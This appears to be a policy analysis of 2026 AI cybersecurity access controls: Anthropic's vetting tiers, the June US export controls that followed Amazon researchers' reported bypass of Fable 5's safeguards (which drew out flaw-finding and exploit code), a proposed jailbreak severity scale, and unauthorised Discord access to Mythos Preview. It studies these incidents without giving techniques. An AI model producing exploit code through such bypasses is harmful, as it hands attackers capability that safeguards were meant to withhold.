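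### Who qualifies for fewer restrictions

Anthropic sorts security work into four categories. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, for everyone. It also blocks Fable from "high-risk dual use" work, which includes breaking into systems for a client and writing code that exploits a flaw. It often allows low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. It aims to allow all ordinary debugging and repairs, but the filter sometimes blocks them.

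Professionals who need more can apply to a vetting scheme, which Anthropic reorganised in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, covering Mythos and some of the company's other models:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
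| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their registration number and describe their security work. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also supply evidence such as professional certificates or a past test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

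Applicants also have to protect their accounts, because a criminal who stole one would gain its privileges. API keys must expire within seven days, and the higher tiers do not allow them. This rule should shorten the misuse of stolen keys, which lasted about three weeks in one case that Anthropic reported. Anthropic's software enforces the rule on keys, but Anthropic relies on the organisation to confirm that it has done background checks on staff.

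An approved tester could still attack a network without permission, so Anthropic requires most participants to let it keep their data for monitoring. It also prohibits extortion, physical damage and several other activities in every tier.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published in August, also announced a service in which Mythos scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer never prompts the model, which removes most opportunities for a jailbreak. The list can still help an attacker, particularly if other people run the same code. The service is open only to business customers on one of Anthropic's larger plans.

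### The June export controls

Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government restricted access to both new models. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

On June 12, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it must obtain a licence before exporting either model or making it available to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans could still use the models under the rule, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched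 both models off for everyone.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the Export Administration Regulations let the Commerce Department inform a particular company that it needs a licence for specific exports. An export-control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used the first power before. Other specialists doubted that either power applied, because customers use a hosted model remotely and the regulations do not control remote access. An essay for the Harvard Law Review discusses whether a company has exported anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. Only the reply crosses the border in that case, whereas a person who downloads an open-weight model abroad receives a copy of the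 weights.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, since every developer's guardrails have such weaknesses. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

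The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. He cited "significant progress" and said appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, he lifted the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

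According to Asokan (2026), in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, Lutnick's stated reason was that Anthropic had worked with the government to address the risks. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* adds that the company had agreed to look for security risks itself, report malicious activity and cooperate on future releases. Anthropic had also trained a classifier against the reported bypass. It is hard to tell how much the classifier mattered compared with these commitments.

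CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, restricted a model whose original safeguards its own specialists apparently rated highly. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says CAISI verified that the new classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic did not attribute that figure to CAISI.

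### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass had given Amazon's researchers no unusual capability. It reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The researchers had demonstrated one exploit, and all eight models Anthropic tested on it could reproduce it, including the small, inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5.

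If that is right, even a perfect filter might have changed little, because Fable 5 would have passed the request to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The controls and the new classifier would then have protected the public very little in these cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, according to Anthropic.

However, the comparison covers only the outputs in Amazon's report. The technique still bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, even if those outputs were minor, and the important question is what else it could have drawn out of the model. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but did not describe a test that used the bypass to look for flaws only Mythos could find. Such a test would have been much more informative than repeating the easy cases on weaker models.

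Anthropic's descriptions of the bypass also differ. On June 12, it mentioned only the discovery of minor, previously known flaws. On June 30, it added the working demonstration but still called the activity routine defensive work. Soon afterwards, it published categories that class writing exploits as high-risk work that Fable should refuse. The demonstration may have been trivial, as the result with Haiku suggests, but it seems to have been the kind of output the guardrails were meant to block.

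The government had a reasonable case for investigating quickly, since nobody outside could have known in the first few days how far the bypass went. Its choice of restriction is harder to defend, because a rule based on nationality did not separate attackers from defenders, and the company could apply it only by cutting off everyone.

### Rating jailbreaks like software flaws

Anthropic argued that the dispute had escalated partly because companies and governments had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Security teams have such a scale for ordinary software, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic drafted an equivalent for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It adds up four scores:

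*S* = *G* + *B* + *W* + *D*

*G* is the capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have. *B* is how many different tasks it works on, *W* is how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and *D* is how easily an attacker can find out about it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the last. If *G* is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 regardless of the other scores. Reviewers can raise the final level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but cannot lower it.

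Anthropic's account of the June bypass implies a *G* of zero, so the scale would rank the event that led the government to restrict two models as informational. The government could still have disagreed, but the dispute would have been about the score for *G*, which both sides could test.

Like software, AI models will always have weaknesses, so defenders have to decide which to repair first. Resilient Cyber cites a 2026 proof by NIST's Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Not every jailbreak is serious, however, so a severity rating is useful. A shared scale also lets a company, a customer and a regulator discuss the same problem without first having to agree on what "severe" means.

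The comparison with CVSS holds less well when conditions change. A CVSS base score describes the flaw itself, whereas a jailbreak's rating depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw. This moving baseline has the same drawback as in decisions to release weights. Anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is comparable to Mythos 5, so a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos 5's hacking abilities would earn a lower *G* than in June, even though attackers in general are now better equipped.

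Some jailbreaks are also harder to fix than others. Variations of a jailbreak may still work after a developer blocks the original, so a rating for a single technique can understate the underlying weakness. The draft partly accounts for this by letting reviewers raise the level when no quick fix exists.

Because the scores are added, secrecy also lowers the total. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero for *D*, and publishing it raises the score. That reflects the real danger, but it could also give companies another argument for discouraging publication.

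Resilient Cyber's warning is based on experience with CVSS. For years, US agencies set repair deadlines largely by CVSS scores, which do not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how important the affected system is. CISA has since moved to a method that considers such factors. The jailbreak scale could have the same weakness, since a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers. Resilient Cyber also wants an independent body to own the scale, because companies should not make the final judgement on flaws in their own products. Resilient Cyber's author helped to found a rival scheme at OWASP, so he has an interest in where the work goes, but the point about independence is sound.

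### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company said it did this at the US government's request and had told the government who the partners were. It planned a wider release within weeks. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* puts the number of partners at 20, citing Bloomberg.

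According to The Next Web (2026), Bloomberg also reported that the government approved access customer by customer. The Next Web calls this the first government-managed access list for a leading American model. OpenAI says only that it shared the names, which would mean that the company, rather than the government, decided whom to trust. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

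This approach was less disruptive than the treatment of Fable 5, since no customer lost a model they were already using. But it was much broader than the Fable filter, which mainly blocked requests in a few dangerous subjects. Even a company that wanted GPT-5.6 for accounting could not use it. Withholding the whole model gives better protection against a bypass that nobody has found yet, so it may be justified for a short period of testing, but it makes little sense as a permanent arrangement.

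OpenAI runs a vetting scheme for security work called Trusted Access for Cyber. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that on April 30 OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security specialists, to verified defenders. The week before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Liu applied to both companies' schemes and found them similar (*Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*).

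### Unauthorised users of Mythos Preview

A small group on Discord reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Citing Bloomberg, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used information from an earlier breach at another company. The group was still using the model later in April, apparently not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, wording that suggests it had not detected the group on its own. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

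The group gained access to a hosted model, which Anthropic could cut off, and nothing in the reports suggests that the group obtained the weights. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have gained access, but this is speculation.

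To illustrate his first point, suppose each authorised person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in during a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 7% with 75 people and over 99% with 5,000. Anthropic's current limits on users reduce the risk within each organisation, but the total risk still grows as Anthropic approves more organisations. A provider that expands such a scheme should assume that some outsiders will get in, and put much of its effort into detecting them.

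### Defenders left outside

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Project Glasswing then had about 200 partners, perhaps one for every thousand that needed those tools. Access alone would not have solved the problem, because Anthropic also said that finding flaws had become easier than checking and repairing them. It responded sensibly in August by offering $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

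Axios reports that the June controls also set back the cyber defences of US allies, which suddenly lost both models. A hospital or power company abroad lost access at the same time as any attackers, even if it had no connection with the bypass.

Access limits can delay or mistakenly block people doing legitimate work. AppSec Santa's author was blocked by Claude one morning and approved through Anthropic's vetting scheme that afternoon. When Resilient Cyber's author asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks for an article, the service switched him to Opus 4.8. Neither lost much time, but both are established in the field and know how to complain or apply for approval.

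Independent researchers can get Defense Access, which covers confirming flaws, but not Red Team Access, which covers writing exploits and testing break-ins. A small testing firm that lacks the usual industry credentials must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show recent client work. These are reasonable signs of a real business, but a talented newcomer would meet none of these requirements. Large companies also find it easier to meet the requirements for managed devices and background checks.

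Checks on who may use a model can't work without excluding some people, and this is easiest to justify while the restricted model is far more capable than any model people can download. Mythos 5.2 may still have such a lead. For work that Kimi K3.1 Pro can already do, Anthropic's limits mostly inconvenience people who would rather use a supervised service, because an attacker can run the open model without applying for access.
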